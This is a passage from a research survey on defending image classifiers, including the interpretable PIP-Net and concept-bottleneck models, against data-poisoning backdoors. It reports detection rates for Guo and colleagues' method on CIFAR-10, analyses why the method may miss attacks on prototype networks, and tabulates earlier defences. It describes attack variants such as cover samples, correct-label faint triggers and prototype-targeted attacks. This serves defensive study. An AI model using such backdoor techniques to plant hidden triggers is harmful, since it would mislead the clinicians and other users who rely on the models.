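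Guo and colleagues combine the safeguards because each fails against different attacks. The first works when the network learns the true classes before the trigger, and the second works when triggered images can be separated from clean ones. An attacker can make that separation harder by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The table shows the share of altered images that each version caught on CIFAR-10.

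| Attack and poisoning rate | Label check alone | Distance weights alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pattern, 5% | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Visible pattern, 0.3% | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended image with cover samples, 5% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Blended image with cover samples, 0.3% | 95% | 7% | 86% |
| Faint pattern with correct labels, 5% | 0% | 91% | 93% |
| Faint pattern with correct labels, 0.3% | 0% | 97% | 93% |

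The full method wrongly flagged only 2 to 3% of the clean images. Across these attacks and a second image collection, its networks were more than 90% accurate, and the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Each of eight rival defences failed against at least one of the attacks. With a single trusted image per class, the method still stopped the visible-pattern attack, though accuracy dropped from 92% to 87%. Training took 4.4 hours instead of 3.8.

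Four other attacks, including one with an ultrasonic trigger in speech recordings, also succeeded less than 2% of the time. Guo and colleagues announce an attack adapted to their defence but report no results for it. They assume the attacker can alter the data but doesn't know the network or the training procedure. The method therefore cannot help a client who receives a finished network from a dishonest trainer.

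Medical data would be a harder test. The images the method wrongly flags could well be rare presentations of a disease, which lie far from a handful of trusted examples. Many medical collections are also unbalanced. Guo and colleagues suggest replacing the even spread across labels with the observed share of each label, but the attacker has already changed those shares in a poisoned collection.

### Why neither result carries over to PIP-Net

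Neither team tested a PIP-Net or any other network that shows its prototypes to users. The repair method acts on the last convolutional layer, whose channels are PIP-Net's prototypes. Further training could change what those channels respond to, so the client would have to produce new pictures of the prototypes and repeat the review.

The repair may also miss a disguising attack that raises only a single presence score. Suppose the averages for the two diagnoses differ by the same amount in all 70 prototypes of the skin network. The cosine between a change in one prototype and the direction from one average to the other is then at most

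$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{70}} \approx 0.12.$$

Such a change is nearly at right angles to the direction the repair penalises. A red herring attack, which changes many prototypes at once, would probably lie closer to that direction. This calculation only shows why a test is needed, because ordinary networks might also respond to triggers through a few channels.

A hospital that trains its own PIP-Net could try the label check from Guo and colleagues' method on the model's presence scores. The same check might catch CAT in a concept model, since a photograph of a crow labelled as a tern should still be closest to the average for crows. But the check would need ten trusted images for each of 200 species, or 2,000 verified photographs, which is about a sixth of the bird collection.

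The table compares these defences with the main earlier ones. Researchers tested some of the methods on medical images, but only against accidental cues or adversarial examples, not a planted backdoor.

| Method | What it protects | Access needed | Attack tested | Medical or driving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGuard | concept models | training data, concept names, control of training | CAT and CAT+ | no |
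| SPECTRA | concept models | control of training | small changes to concept scores, no backdoor | no |
| Sinha and colleagues' training on altered images | concept models | control of training | adversarial examples, no backdoor | knee X-rays |
| CBDebug | PIP-Net and concept models | training data, control of training, a reviewer | accidental cues, no backdoor | skin photographs |
| Nauta and colleagues' disabling of prototypes | PIP-Net | weights, images that show the cue | accidental cues, no backdoor | skin photographs, X-rays |
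| Gautam and colleagues' clustering of relevance maps | ProtoPNet | training data, weights | yellow square on stop signs | traffic signs |
| Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense | ordinary networks | weights, clean images | patches, blended images, warping, worn objects | traffic signs |
| Prototype-Guided Robust Learning | ordinary networks | training data, control of training, a few trusted images | patterns, blended images, warping, sound | no |
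| Activation clustering | ordinary networks | training data, weights | sticker on stop signs | traffic signs |
| Spectral signatures | ordinary networks | training data, control of training | small patterns and single pixels | no |
| Neural Cleanse, as Lai and colleagues used it | one concept model | finished model, clean images | CAT, which it missed | no |
| Xiang and colleagues' transferability test | two-class networks | finished network, clean images | patches and added patterns | no |
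| STRIP | ordinary networks | running model, clean images | triggers that force one class | traffic signs |
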